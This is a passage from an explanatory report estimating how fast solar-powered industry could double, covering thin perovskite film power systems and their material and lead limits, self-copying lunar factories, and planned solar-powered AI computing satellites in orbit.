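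The median is close to the 1.6 years Binder calculates from US industry accounts. The same calculation gives only 29 days for machine tools and 19 days for steel. A faster solar power system would remove the tightest limit on growth, but even if energy cost nothing, machine tools and steel would still limit today's economy to doubling about every five and a half months.

### A panel as thin as plastic sheeting

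Binder's panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Machines unroll the panel and staple it to the ground. It generates electricity in two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, compared with 150 to 200 micrometres for the silicon wafers in today's cells.

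| Part of the panel | Grams per square metre | Megajoules per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic front, back and filling | 68 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6 | 1.20 |
| Two perovskite layers | 5 | 0.29 |
| Electrical contacts and scratch coating | 10 | 0.23 |
| Steel staples | 11 | 0.14 |
| Forming and laminating the film | – | 0.32 |
| Total | 100 | 4.08 |

A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the panel converts 25 per cent of this and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, leaving 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, a square metre of panel generates 4.08 megajoules in about 28 hours.

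The energy needed to make the panel depends more on how thin its layers are than on which materials they use. Most of the materials take between 13 and 60 megajoules per kilogram to make, and the most energy-intensive, aluminium oxide, takes 200. Thickness varies far more, from tens of nanometres for some contacts to 50 micrometres for the plastic filling. Halving the amount of plastic would save more energy than switching to one that takes 20 per cent less energy per kilogram.

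Published studies support this. Sekkat and colleagues found a median payback time of four months for panels with two perovskite layers and no silicon. Replacing silicon thus cuts the payback from eighteen months to four, and reaching 28 hours takes another hundredfold reduction. Much of that has to come from leaving out glass. The front glass of an ordinary panel weighs 5 to 7.5 kilograms per square metre, at least fifty times as much as Binder's entire film. The rest depends on efficient mass production, which is an assumption because the published studies are mostly of laboratory devices.

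A film this thin won't last for decades, but making equipment last longer adds little to growth in a fast-growing economy. If the stock of panels doubles every 16 days, a panel that fails after 53 days has made 90 per cent of the contribution to growth that one that lasted forever would make. Heavier panels would last longer, but the industry would have fewer of them now.

### Cables, power lines and batteries

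Making the film takes less than a fifth of the energy needed to build the system. The rest goes into building the equipment that stores the power overnight and carries it to factories, which Binder places 1,000 kilometres away in his main example.

Copper cables collect the current from each hectare of panels and take it to a converter, which raises the voltage from 1,500 to 500,000 volts so that the power line can be thinner. Engineers today would choose silicon carbide for the converter's switches, but its crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks. Binder uses ordinary silicon instead, which requires a heavier iron core. Making the cables and converter takes 1.9 megajoules per square metre of panel, nearly half as much as making the film.

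The power line is conventional, with bare aluminium conductors on steel towers. A higher voltage would save aluminium but require taller towers, and 500,000 volts is close to the best compromise. Building 1,000 kilometres of line takes 0.44 megajoules of energy for each watt the line carries.

Storage is difficult because the same chemical bonds limit how much energy a battery can hold and determine how much energy its materials take to make. Most batteries therefore take far more energy to build than they can store at one time. Iron-air batteries avoid much of this energy use because they start with iron ore, which needs almost no processing. Charging turns the ore into metal, and discharging lets the metal rust again. Binder's version takes 3.8 megajoules to build per megajoule of storage. Lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

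Iron-air batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, so the system needs extra panels to charge them. But they let the power line carry a steady current, whereas a line without storage must carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium conductor. Once the line is longer than somewhere between 500 and 1,000 kilometres, the aluminium saved more than makes up for building the batteries. The batteries hold half a day's supply, which is enough for a night but not for a cloudy week.

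### Adding up the energy

The table gives the energy needed to build each part of the system, per watt of average power that reaches the factories.

| Part | Megajoules per watt | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so it takes 10.4 days to produce the 0.90 megajoules used to build that capacity. If all the energy went into making copies and nothing else slowed the process, the system would double in about a week.

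Over its one-year life, the system would return about 35 times the energy invested in it. A silicon panel with a payback time of 1.5 years returns 17 to 20 times the energy invested in it over 25 to 30 years. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, Lemoine (2025) adds energy to a standard model of economic growth and finds that solar panels made by robots can drive long-run growth if their energy return is high enough. Growth within weeks also requires the energy to come back quickly, which is the throwaway system's main advantage.

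Better technology could shorten the payback time further, but only to a physical minimum. Metals occur in ore mostly as compounds, and separating them takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the method. For aluminium the minimum is 29 megajoules per kilogram, compared with the 76 that Binder assumes for current production. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. If every material in the system took only its minimum energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

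### Factories and delays

The 10.4-day figure excludes the energy needed to build factories. Including it would normally add little, because that energy is spread over years of production. It matters more in an industry that doubles every two weeks, because most of the factories are new and have produced very little so far.

Building an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million megajoules, as much as goes into the metal it produces in 16 days. If the industry grows by 5.4 per cent a day, the average cell is only 19 days old. Building the cells then adds more than 80 per cent to the energy cost of the aluminium. Binder makes the same estimate for 36 processes and gets

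**growth rate × (10.4 + 154 × growth rate) = 1**

with the growth rate measured per day. The second term in the brackets is the extra payback time due to factories, and it rises with growth because faster growth means younger factories. The solution is 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays raise this to 16 days. The materials for the power system spend an average of two or three days in processing and installation, partly because a field finished at sunset can't generate power until morning. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, but the hottest would take up to five because their linings crack if heated too quickly.

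Systems without long power lines could grow faster. The payback times below leave out the factories, while the doubling times include them.

| Distance to factories | Batteries | Energy payback | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the panels | No | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to the panels | Yes | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km | No | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
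| 1,000 km | Yes | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The factory designs are the least certain part of the calculation. The AI model Claude estimated the lightest plant that could carry out each process for a year, and nobody has built such plants. Binder repeated the calculation with as much capital as today's factories and their suppliers use, and the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days, not counting delays. The system would still double more than ten times faster than an economy running on present-day panels, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's plants being as light as planned.

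The 16-day doubling time is the minimum for this design at today's energy use per kilogram, not a forecast. Binder counts the energy for the power system and the factories that make it, but not for the robots or computers that would run them. He also assumes that nobody uses the power for anything else. If half went elsewhere, the doubling time before delays would rise from 13 to 21 days. He expects mining and smelting to keep up, but thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be slower because their supply chains are longer.

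### Materials that would run short

Binder compares the amount of each element in the system with the world's reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today. The fourth column below shows the reserves divided by the amount needed per petawatt.

| Element | Needed for 1 petawatt (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves last until | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
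| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 61 terawatts | Perovskite |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 69 terawatts | Perovskite |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts | Layers next to the perovskite |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 terawatts | Batteries |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts | Cables and converters |
| Lead | 61 | 95 | 1,600 terawatts | Perovskite |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 terawatts | Towers and batteries |

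Caesium and iodine would run out first, at three to four times the world's present energy supply. Binder rounds this to about 100 terawatts and puts the limit for tin near 1 petawatt. Tin may run out sooner than the table indicates, because the 12 million tonnes covers only the tin oxide layers, and the lower perovskite in today's cells of this kind also contains tin. Including it would nearly double the amount needed, and reserves would run out at about 270 terawatts.

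Binder's own figures suggest that copper would become a limit before panels covered most of the land, although he writes that this would happen only afterwards. Delivering 1 petawatt through batteries and long power lines takes about 38 million square kilometres of panels, a quarter of the world's land. Copper reserves would run out shortly after panels reached that area. Even the 1,500 million tonnes of known resources, which include deposits not yet worth mining, would last only until panels covered about 43 per cent of the land.

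Losses in the same batteries and power lines also lower the total power available on land. Panels covering all land could generate 6 petawatts, but only about 4 would reach the factories, even if every place were as sunny as Binder's example. Delivering 18 terawatts, Binder's figure for the world's present energy supply, would take about 680,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Texas.

Most of these elements have substitutes. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and factories that ran only by day would need almost no nickel. Binder's panel already avoids three scarce metals common in perovskite cells, using zinc oxide instead of indium in the transparent contact and carbon instead of gold or silver on the back. Wagner, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *The Resource Demand of Terawatt-Scale Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics*, recommend similar changes. Sekkat and colleagues report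 efficiencies above 28 per cent for perovskite-on-silicon cells with zinc oxide contacts, though manufacturers would still have to apply the oxide without damaging the perovskite.

Caesium is harder to replace because it stabilises the upper perovskite layer. According to Wagner and colleagues, adding a terawatt of peak capacity a year would take about 11 times the world's caesium output, and mining probably can't expand that much. Researchers have made suitable perovskites without caesium, but these are less stable and have more defects. That might be acceptable in a panel that needs to last only a few months.

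No similar replacement is available for iodine, so most of it would have to come from the sea. A petawatt would take about a thousandth of all the iodine in the oceans. Even with perfect extraction, raising the seawater needed by 10 metres would take about 15 per cent as much energy as building the whole system.

Reserve figures also don't measure how fast mines can expand. Wagner and colleagues estimate that a terawatt of peak capacity takes 37 per cent of a year's iodine output. Delivering 18 terawatts on average would require about 170 terawatts of peak capacity, which would take about sixty years of iodine production at the present rate. If the system doubled from 18 to 36 terawatts in 16 days, suppliers would have to provide that much iodine in the same 16 days. Iodine extraction would need to grow enormously before the panels could multiply at full speed.

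### Large panels and long lives

Binder assumes that rolls of film covering whole deserts would be 25 per cent efficient. Small cells with two perovskite layers have reached 30.1 per cent. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers at Nanjing University and the company Renshine Solar reported a certified efficiency of 26.2 per cent for a module of 65 square centimetres, about the size of a playing card.

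Some modules with a single perovskite layer are much larger. pv magazine's *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficiency for large-area perovskite solar modules* (2026) reports a certified efficiency of 22.0 per cent for a 0.72-square-metre module. The Chinese company UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales claim 19.6 per cent for a 2.81-square-metre module, according to Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026). Trinasolar (2026) has made a 3.1-square-metre module with an efficiency of about 28 per cent, but its lower layer is silicon, which would bring back the long payback time.

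If the efficiency were 19.6 per cent instead of 25, the system's energy payback time would rise by only about half a day, because most of the energy needed to build it goes into power lines and batteries. But if making the film took ten times as much energy as Binder calculates, the payback time would rise from 10 to about 26 days.

Durability is improving, but results vary widely. The Chinese modules in pv magazine's report kept 96 per cent of their efficiency after 2,200 hours of operation. If the test lamps were as bright as full sun, the modules received as much light as Binder's site gets in fifteen months. A smaller module kept about 95 per cent after 5,000 hours, according to pv magazine's *Researchers achieve record perovskite solar module stability* (2026).

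Cells with two perovskite layers have done worse. *Divergent Solid-state Conversion Pathways in Evaporated All-perovskite Tandem Solar Cells* (2026) describes one that lost a fifth of its output after just over 130 hours of full light, which is about as much light as the site gets in 27 days. Alternating light and darkness causes further damage. In *A Simultaneous Synergistic Protection Mechanism in Hybrid Perovskite-Organic Multi-junctions* (2025), perovskite cells of the kind used for upper layers lost 33 per cent of their performance after 61 day-night cycles, while similar cells with an organic solar cell beneath them lost very little.

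These losses would ruin a panel meant to last 25 years, but a fast-growing industry could tolerate them. If a panel steadily lost a third of its output every two months, its contribution to growth would fall by only about an eighth, because early output counts most.

Sudden failure outdoors is a greater danger. pv magazine's *One-year perovskite solar module testing shows promising outdoor stability* (2026) describes a year-long test of two modules in northern Italy by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. One module's efficiency fell from above 15 per cent to between 12 and 13 per cent, and the other's fell below 7 per cent. Both modules had glass on the front and back. Binder's film would have only plastic and a micrometre of aluminium oxide on each side to keep out water, and none of these tests covered anything so thin.

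Other parts of the system are also unproven. Researchers have run the batteries' iron-based catalyst for only hundreds of hours, compared with the 8,760 hours in a year. The risk is small because, if it does not last, simpler catalysts could replace it and lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55 to about 50 per cent. Prototype converters have achieved the power density that Binder assumes, but nobody makes them by the million. Industry already mass-produces the plastic, aluminium conductors and steel towers.

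### Lead and yearly waste

Each square metre of film would contain about 1.6 grams of water-soluble lead. This is 1.6 per cent of the film's weight, 16 times the limit of 1,000 parts per million in the European Union's rules on hazardous substances. Sekkat and colleagues cite perovskite modules with 30 parts per million or less, but those figures probably include the weight of the glass. Leaving out the glass makes the panel quick to copy, but it also removes most of the protection against lead leaking out during a hailstorm.

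If all the lead from one year's film ended up in the top inch of soil, it would add about 40 milligrams per kilogram. After six years the total would be close to 250 milligrams per kilogram, the level at which plants in one experiment absorbed far more lead than usual. Other studies suggest that soil would hold most of the lead in place. In one test, chemicals that bind lead slowed its release into flowing water by a factor of 18, even from scratched film, but researchers don't yet know how long this protection lasts.

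The system would produce little waste while it was growing. If it started from the solar power of 2025 and doubled every 16 days, it would run out of land in less than eight months, before the first films wore out. After that, it would need new film every year. Replacing the whole system would take only about 3 per cent of its energy, but a system delivering 1 petawatt would discard nearly 4 billion tonnes of film a year. Sekkat and colleagues cite an estimate of 160 million tonnes for all the waste from silicon panels up to 2050.

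The industry would also have to recover scarce elements from the old film. Mild solvents dissolve perovskite, so recycling it may be easier than recycling silicon panels. But the tin and lead compounds dissolve together, and nobody has yet shown a complete process for separating and reusing them. If all of today's iodine reserves were in use, replacing a loss of 1 per cent a year would take about twice the world's present iodine output.

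## Self-copying factories on the Moon

On the Moon, anything local industry can't make has to arrive by rocket. Freitas and Merkle describe a plan to land 100 tons of equipment that would turn lunar soil into a million tons of solar cells, enough for 500 gigawatts. The job would take 6,000 years if the equipment made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it also copied itself.

In 1980, a NASA team designed a 100-tonne lunar factory that would copy itself from the start. Metzger and colleagues later proposed landing less than 10 tonnes of equipment at first and letting it grow into a self-copying industry over about 20 years.

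### NASA's 100-tonne seed

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe a factory that would land as a single package and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. It would work like this:

1. Paving robots melt the ground into basalt slabs with focused sunlight, which gives the factory a floor.
2. Mining robots, built like front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring in the soil.
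3. A chemical plant dissolves the soil in hydrofluoric acid and separates out metals, silicon and oxygen.
4. Furnaces and lasers turn the metals and melted rock into parts, and robots assemble the parts into machines.
5. Mining robots refill the inner side of the pit with waste, and the factory expands over it.

Solar panels on thin posts form a roof over the whole disc. The table gives the team's estimates for a factory that makes 100 tonnes of machinery in a year of operation.

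| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Solar roof | 22 | – |
| Making parts | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 | – |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

The team settled on 100 tonnes, near the middle of the mass range, and 1.7 megawatts, near the bottom of the power range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the chemical plant. If the factory needed 11.5 megawatts, its solar roof would weigh about 150 tonnes instead of 22. The lower total also leaves out 3 tonnes of equipment that the study lists for making electronics.

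According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the team chose the factory's mass and copying time first, then estimated what equipment would be needed. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much, and partly because a former head of NASA had already used the figure in public. It chose one year for similar reasons. The copying time that puts the factory beside the auxons on Freitas and Merkle's chart is therefore a target the team set in advance.

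### One working year takes two years

The copying time also counts only the time the factory is working. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, an appendix to the study, explains that the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF) stands idle during the two-week lunar night because it has no power. A year of working time therefore takes two calendar years.

Freitas and Gilbreath give two growth schedules. In the slower one, a copy contributes nothing until it is complete, so the industry doubles every working year. In the faster, no-lag schedule, each new machine starts work at once and helps to build the next, so the industry grows at a rate of 1 per working year and doubles in about 17 calendar months.

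| Calendar years after landing | Yearly output, slower schedule (tonnes) | Yearly output, faster schedule (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 51,000 | 1.2 million |
| 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach a million tonnes a year in "just 10 years" and roughly match all human industry in 18. Those are working years on the faster schedule, so the calendar times are 20 and 36 years. On the slower schedule, output after 36 years would be about 280 times smaller.

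About 3 billion seeds would cover the Moon, and on the slower schedule there would be that many about 65 years after landing. Half of them would be in darkness at any time, so they would generate roughly 2.5 petawatts on average. The practical limit is lower, because seeds covering the whole surface would leave no ground to mine.

### How the team estimated closure

The team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain enough of each element:

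**extraction ratio = share of the element in the machines / (share in the soil × share recovered)**

If the machines were half iron, each kilogram of machinery would take about 4 kilograms of soil, because the soil of the lunar plains is 13.2 per cent iron and the team assumed that the factory could recover 93 per cent of it. If the machines were also 1 per cent copper, each kilogram would take about 750 kilograms of soil, because the soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper. The factory can take all its elements from the same soil, so the amount it has to dig depends on whichever element requires the most soil.

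With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, making a kilogram of machinery entirely from lunar soil would take 2,984 kilograms of soil. A simpler mix of 28 elements would take 1,631 kilograms, and the team's own list of 18 would take 45. Over 90 per cent closure would take only 2 to 14 kilograms in all three cases. Because the last few per cent require so much more digging, Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that importing the scarcest elements may be cheaper.

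*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix, estimates that a factory able to produce all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. The short list avoids this long copying time partly by leaving out copper, since the factory makes its wiring from aluminium. It still includes sodium, chlorine and fluorine, although *Lunar Demandite* lists sodium and the halogens, which include chlorine and fluorine, among the elements the Moon lacks.

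Fluorine is a particular problem because the chemical plant runs on hydrofluoric acid. Turning all the metals and silicon in a kilogram of soil into fluorides takes about a kilogram of fluorine, but that soil contains only 174 milligrams. If the plant lost more than about 0.02 per cent of its fluorine with each batch, the fluorine in the soil couldn't replace the loss.

Energy is less of a problem. A working year at 1.7 megawatts provides about 540 megajoules per kilogram of new machinery, several times what industrial machinery takes to make on Earth. But the factory processes 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, so that is only 12 megajoules per kilogram of soil, slightly less than the minimum for removing the oxygen from ordinary soil. The factory would therefore have to extract the scarce elements without breaking down everything else.

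The closure estimate is promising but incomplete. The team showed on paper that the factory could make every chemical on its list from lunar soil and other chemicals on the list. A full demonstration would also require working out the mass of each element in every machine, which the team didn't do. Even with pure silicon, the factory would still need equipment to make chips from it.

### Starting with machines that can't copy themselves

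Metzger and colleagues reduce the launch mass by not requiring the first machines to copy themselves. Their first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It uses 64 kilowatts and makes 4 kilograms of parts an hour.

This set can't make good alloys or electronics, so the second generation is worse than the first and weighs 2.5 times as much for the same capacity. Metzger and colleagues compare it to machinery from the 1700s. The third generation weighs 1.5 times as much as Earth-built machines, and later generations weigh the same as Earth-built ones.

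The crude generations are worthwhile because they can make heavy equipment that better generations need and that would be expensive to launch from Earth. Engineers already know how to make steel, plastics and chips, so they only have to adapt the methods to the Moon. Earth supplies the parts that the lunar industry can't yet make.

| Generation | Landed from Earth | Made on the Moon | Electronics imported | Control of the robots |
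|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | All | From Earth or a lunar outpost |
| 2 | Electronics boxes, robots | The same materials | All | Remote |
| 2.5 | Electronics boxes, robots | Also plastics, rubber, some chemicals and crude electronic components | Nearly all | Remote |
| 3 | Chips, robots' cameras and motors | Also simple fabrics, more chemicals, circuit boards and robot bodies | 10% | Remote, with trials of autonomy |
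| 4 | Mainly chips | Advanced materials, chipmaking machines | 5% | Closely supervised autonomy |
| 5 | A few electronic parts | Chips and robots | 1% | Loosely supervised autonomy |
| 6 | Nothing | Everything | None | Nearly full autonomy |

The robots become more capable as the lunar industry develops. Metzger and colleagues rate them on roboticist Hans Moravec's scale, in which a "lizard-level" robot recognises objects by their function and a "mouse-level" robot learns from success and failure. They expected lizard-level robots by 2020 and mouse-level robots by 2030, and they think mouse-level robots are enough for the lunar industry to become independent.

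Until then, people on Earth operate the robots despite a delay of about 2.5 seconds. The operator works in a simulation that responds immediately, and the robot on the Moon copies the movements.

### Why even chips become too heavy to launch

Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5 per cent of its mass. If factories on the Moon made everything except chips, and chips were a tenth of the electronics by mass, each new set would need only 39 kilograms from Earth. The table shows how this amount changes as the industry grows. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing a kilogram near a lunar pole requires launching 4 kilograms into low Earth orbit, at about $10,000 a kilogram, so each kilogram landed costs about $40,000, excluding the trip from orbit to the Moon.

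| Doublings so far | Size of the industry (tonnes) | Electronics for the next doubling (tonnes) | Chips for the next doubling (tonnes) | Cost of launching the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 0.39 | 0.04 | $1.6 million |
| 10 | 7,900 | 400 | 40 | $1.6 billion |
| 20 | 8.1 million | 410,000 | 41,000 | $1.6 trillion |
| 30 | 8.3 billion | 420 million | 42 million | $1,700 trillion |

Cheaper rockets would only postpone the problem. If launches cost a hundredth as much, the industry could afford between six and seven more doublings.

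The Moon therefore needs its own lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. In the model, the third generation makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment for the dust-free buildings that chipmaking requires, and the fourth sets aside 10 tonnes of metal to reinforce them. The first lunar chips would be cruder than those made on Earth.

Metzger and colleagues set the shares of electronics in the generation table as targets in the model, but they don't design a chip plant to meet them. They expect that after a few more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. This expectation is the weakest part of the plan. If that progress took ten years longer than expected, either the industry would stop growing exponentially or spending on launches would rise rapidly.

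### What 12 or 41 tonnes would grow into

In the cheaper of the two main cases, the industry imports 12 tonnes from Earth over about 20 years. The printers run at half their full rate on average, and the industry stays near 100 tonnes until it can make its own electronics. It ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the other case, the printers run at full speed, so the growing industry needs more imports, 41 tonnes in all. It ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

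Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes in 20 years takes 12.3 doublings, or one every 19 months. Doubling once more with imported chips would take about 200 tonnes of chips, five times all the cargo landed up to then. The case with 29 tonnes less cargo reaches the same scale about eight years later, a small delay for that saving.

Launching the 12 tonnes to low Earth orbit, together with the fuel and vehicles to land them on the Moon, would cost about $0.5 billion, compared with $4 billion for NASA's 100-tonne seed. Neither figure includes developing the machines or paying people to operate them from Earth.

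After that, Metzger and colleagues let the industry triple every year. It passes the energy use of the United States after 11 years and exceeds it a billionfold about two decades later. But in their model, each set of machines can make at most two new sets a year, so tripling is the maximum. Sustaining that rate for more than 30 years is a much stronger assumption than any they make about the first 20 years.

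The first 20 years depend heavily on how fast the printers work. The two main cases assume that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take ten years. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time needs nearly six months to print its own weight. Metzger and colleagues write three months, but their figures give six. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in aluminium or iron, which should raise output to 1 kilogram an hour.

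Slow robots can be almost as big a problem. If assembly took three times as long as planned, the project would need 83 tonnes from Earth, mostly because it would need more robots early on. Without the extra robots, the build-up would take another six to eight years.

### A factory run by people

Shubov proposes ordinary industrial machines instead of general-purpose 3D printers. He estimates that most of these machines make their own weight in products within a few days. This is far faster than a 3D printer, but a machine that makes steel pipe can't make anything else, so the factory needs many different machines. He thinks designing the equipment that shapes and assembles parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

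His factory is "guided", meaning that people run it. If it is on the Moon, they run it from Earth. It makes simple machines and imports the most complicated ones. He expects that, with a doubling time of less than a year, it would become a large colony within two decades.

The crew would have to grow with the factory. If 100 people could run the first factory, the same methods would take about 100,000 people after ten doublings and 100 million after twenty.

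### Power through the lunar night

NASA's factory would need about 600 megawatt-hours of stored energy to work through the lunar night. Lithium-ion batteries with that capacity, at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, would weigh about 3,000 tonnes, thirty times as much as the factory.

A nuclear reactor would be far lighter. The designs that Shubov surveys for plants above 1 megawatt all weigh less than 30 kilograms per kilowatt, so a reactor for this factory would weigh at most about 50 tonnes. But lunar soil contains less than one part per million uranium, so each new reactor would probably need fuel from Earth.

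The other option is to build where the night is short. The lunar south pole has limited areas of near-continuous sunlight, while places near the equator have a regular cycle of day and night (NASA, 2025). Metzger and colleagues assume that a polar industry has power 70 per cent of the time. If it had power only 40 per cent of the time, it would end up less than a tenth of the size.

This advantage would shrink as the industry grew. A thousand NASA seeds would cover about 11 square kilometres, and a large enough industry would have to spread from the sunniest ridges to darker ground. The Sun also stays low at the poles, so flat roofs like the 1980 design's would catch little light. SpaceNews' *Lockheed Martin unveils solar power array for Artemis program* describes vertical panels that reach up to 20 metres, above the shadows of boulders and crater rims. Lockheed has tested a prototype with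 simulated lunar soil and at -230 °C. Thousands of these panels would shade one another, although a few would suit an outpost.

### What engineers can make from lunar soil

Work on producing oxygen is the most advanced. Besides the field tests in Hawaii, engineers have developed RESOLVE, a 72-kilogram package for extracting water ice and making oxygen from ilmenite, an ore of iron and titanium. *Are self replicating machines feasible* uses RESOLVE as the starting point for a self-copying machine. But nobody has yet reported making oxygen, metal or solar cells on the Moon.

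Planned production is also small. The *LunA-10 Government Integration Team Framework* (2025), an outline of a future lunar economy from the US defence research agency DARPA, includes early plants that would make 100 kilograms of oxygen a year. The gas plant in Metzger and colleagues' first set would make about 11 tonnes of product a year, more than a hundred times as much. DARPA's outline also includes 50 tons of recycled material a year, so scrap may be a more important early source than soil.

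Metal production is further behind. The mineral-sorting method that the 1980 team chose worked in early tests on simulated soil, but the acid process would corrode ordinary pipes and tanks. Engineers also know much less about the soil at any lunar site than they would want before designing a smelter on Earth.

German scientists have proposed making perovskite solar cells on the Moon, pv magazine reports. Lunar soil contains only about two parts per billion of iodine, so the iodine would have to come from Earth. Supplying it would be easy at first, because Binder's solar power system uses about 90 grams per kilowatt, but at that rate a terawatt would take about 90,000 tonnes.

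Dust would affect all this equipment. The 1980 team expected it to cause few problems in a factory without walls, provided that separate robots worked inside and outside. An open factory may work for casting basalt, but making chips requires protection from dust, so Metzger and colleagues include sealed buildings.

### Testing self-copying on Earth

The 1980 team proposed testing the idea on Earth in four steps. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. The robot would then assemble other useful products. Next, it would have to make all the parts from metal bars and sheets, including the parts of the machines that make parts. Finally, it would start from soil or ore.

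Factories have long done something close to the first step. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plant, announced in 1980, where robots would make other robots with only 100 people supervising. The third step is much harder, and the RepRap printer is still far from achieving it. Shubov wrote in 2021 that no self-copying factory existed, and nobody has announced one since. The first three steps need no rocket or lunar soil, so companies that want to build satellites on the Moon could try them in an ordinary workshop.

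## Solar-powered computing in orbit and the plans of 2025 and 2026

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, hopes to build satellites on the Moon one day. Before that, it plans to build up to a million on Earth and launch them into orbit, each carrying AI chips powered by sunlight. By early December 2026 it had a licence for the whole million but hadn't launched any. Google and the start-up Starcloud had each launched a small test satellite, and a Chinese project had launched twelve.

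These satellites would use their power for computing, not for making copies of themselves, so their number could grow only as fast as factories on Earth could build them and rockets could launch them.

### What companies have launched and promised

SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on 30 January 2026 for permission to operate a constellation of one million satellites. The company called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC, 2026), meaning one that uses all the power of its star. The FCC approved the constellation, named Starmind, on 25 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX will lose the licence unless it has one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million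 by 2040. Between 2035 and 2038, the required fleet doubles about every 15 months.

Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) puts the average computing power of each satellite at 175 kilowatts. A million satellites would use 175 gigawatts, about three times what all the world's data centres drew in 2025. In June, Musk had described a smaller design with 120 kilowatts of steady power and planned to open a dedicated satellite factory by the end of 2027, according to 24 Канал's *Илон Маск хочет отправить в космос миллион спутников с искусственным интеллектом*.

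SpaceX has brought its first launch forward. In May it told investors that it would start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", Fortune (2026) reports. By August, Musk was promising a first launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 and large numbers in 2028, according to Inc. Russia (2026). But he has pushed back his forecast of when orbit will become the cheapest place to run AI, from two or three years in January to as many as five.

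| Project | In orbit by early December 2026 | Next target |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | Nothing | First satellite in late 2027 |
| Google, Project Suncatcher | One satellite with four AI chips | Two linked satellites in 2027 |
| Starcloud | One 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia chip | A 200-kilowatt satellite, planned for October 2026 |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation, China | 12 satellites | – |
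| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | Nothing | 51,600 satellites, awaiting a licence |

Google announced its Suncatcher project in November 2025 and launched its test satellite on 1 October 2026. The satellite generates about a kilowatt, less than a hundredth of what one Starmind satellite would need. It can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). In late October it ran Google's language model Gemma 4 and sent back a haiku. Google wants to eventually fly groups of 81 satellites within a kilometre of one another and have them share work by laser.

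Starcloud did something similar earlier, launching an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and running an older Gemma model on it a month later, according to The Next Web (2026). In late November 2026, The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* still credited Starcloud only with its 2025 flight. The Chinese satellites have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

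These tests show that ordinary AI chips can work in orbit for months. Nobody has yet tested a satellite with anything like Starmind's power.

### Why a panel yields more in orbit

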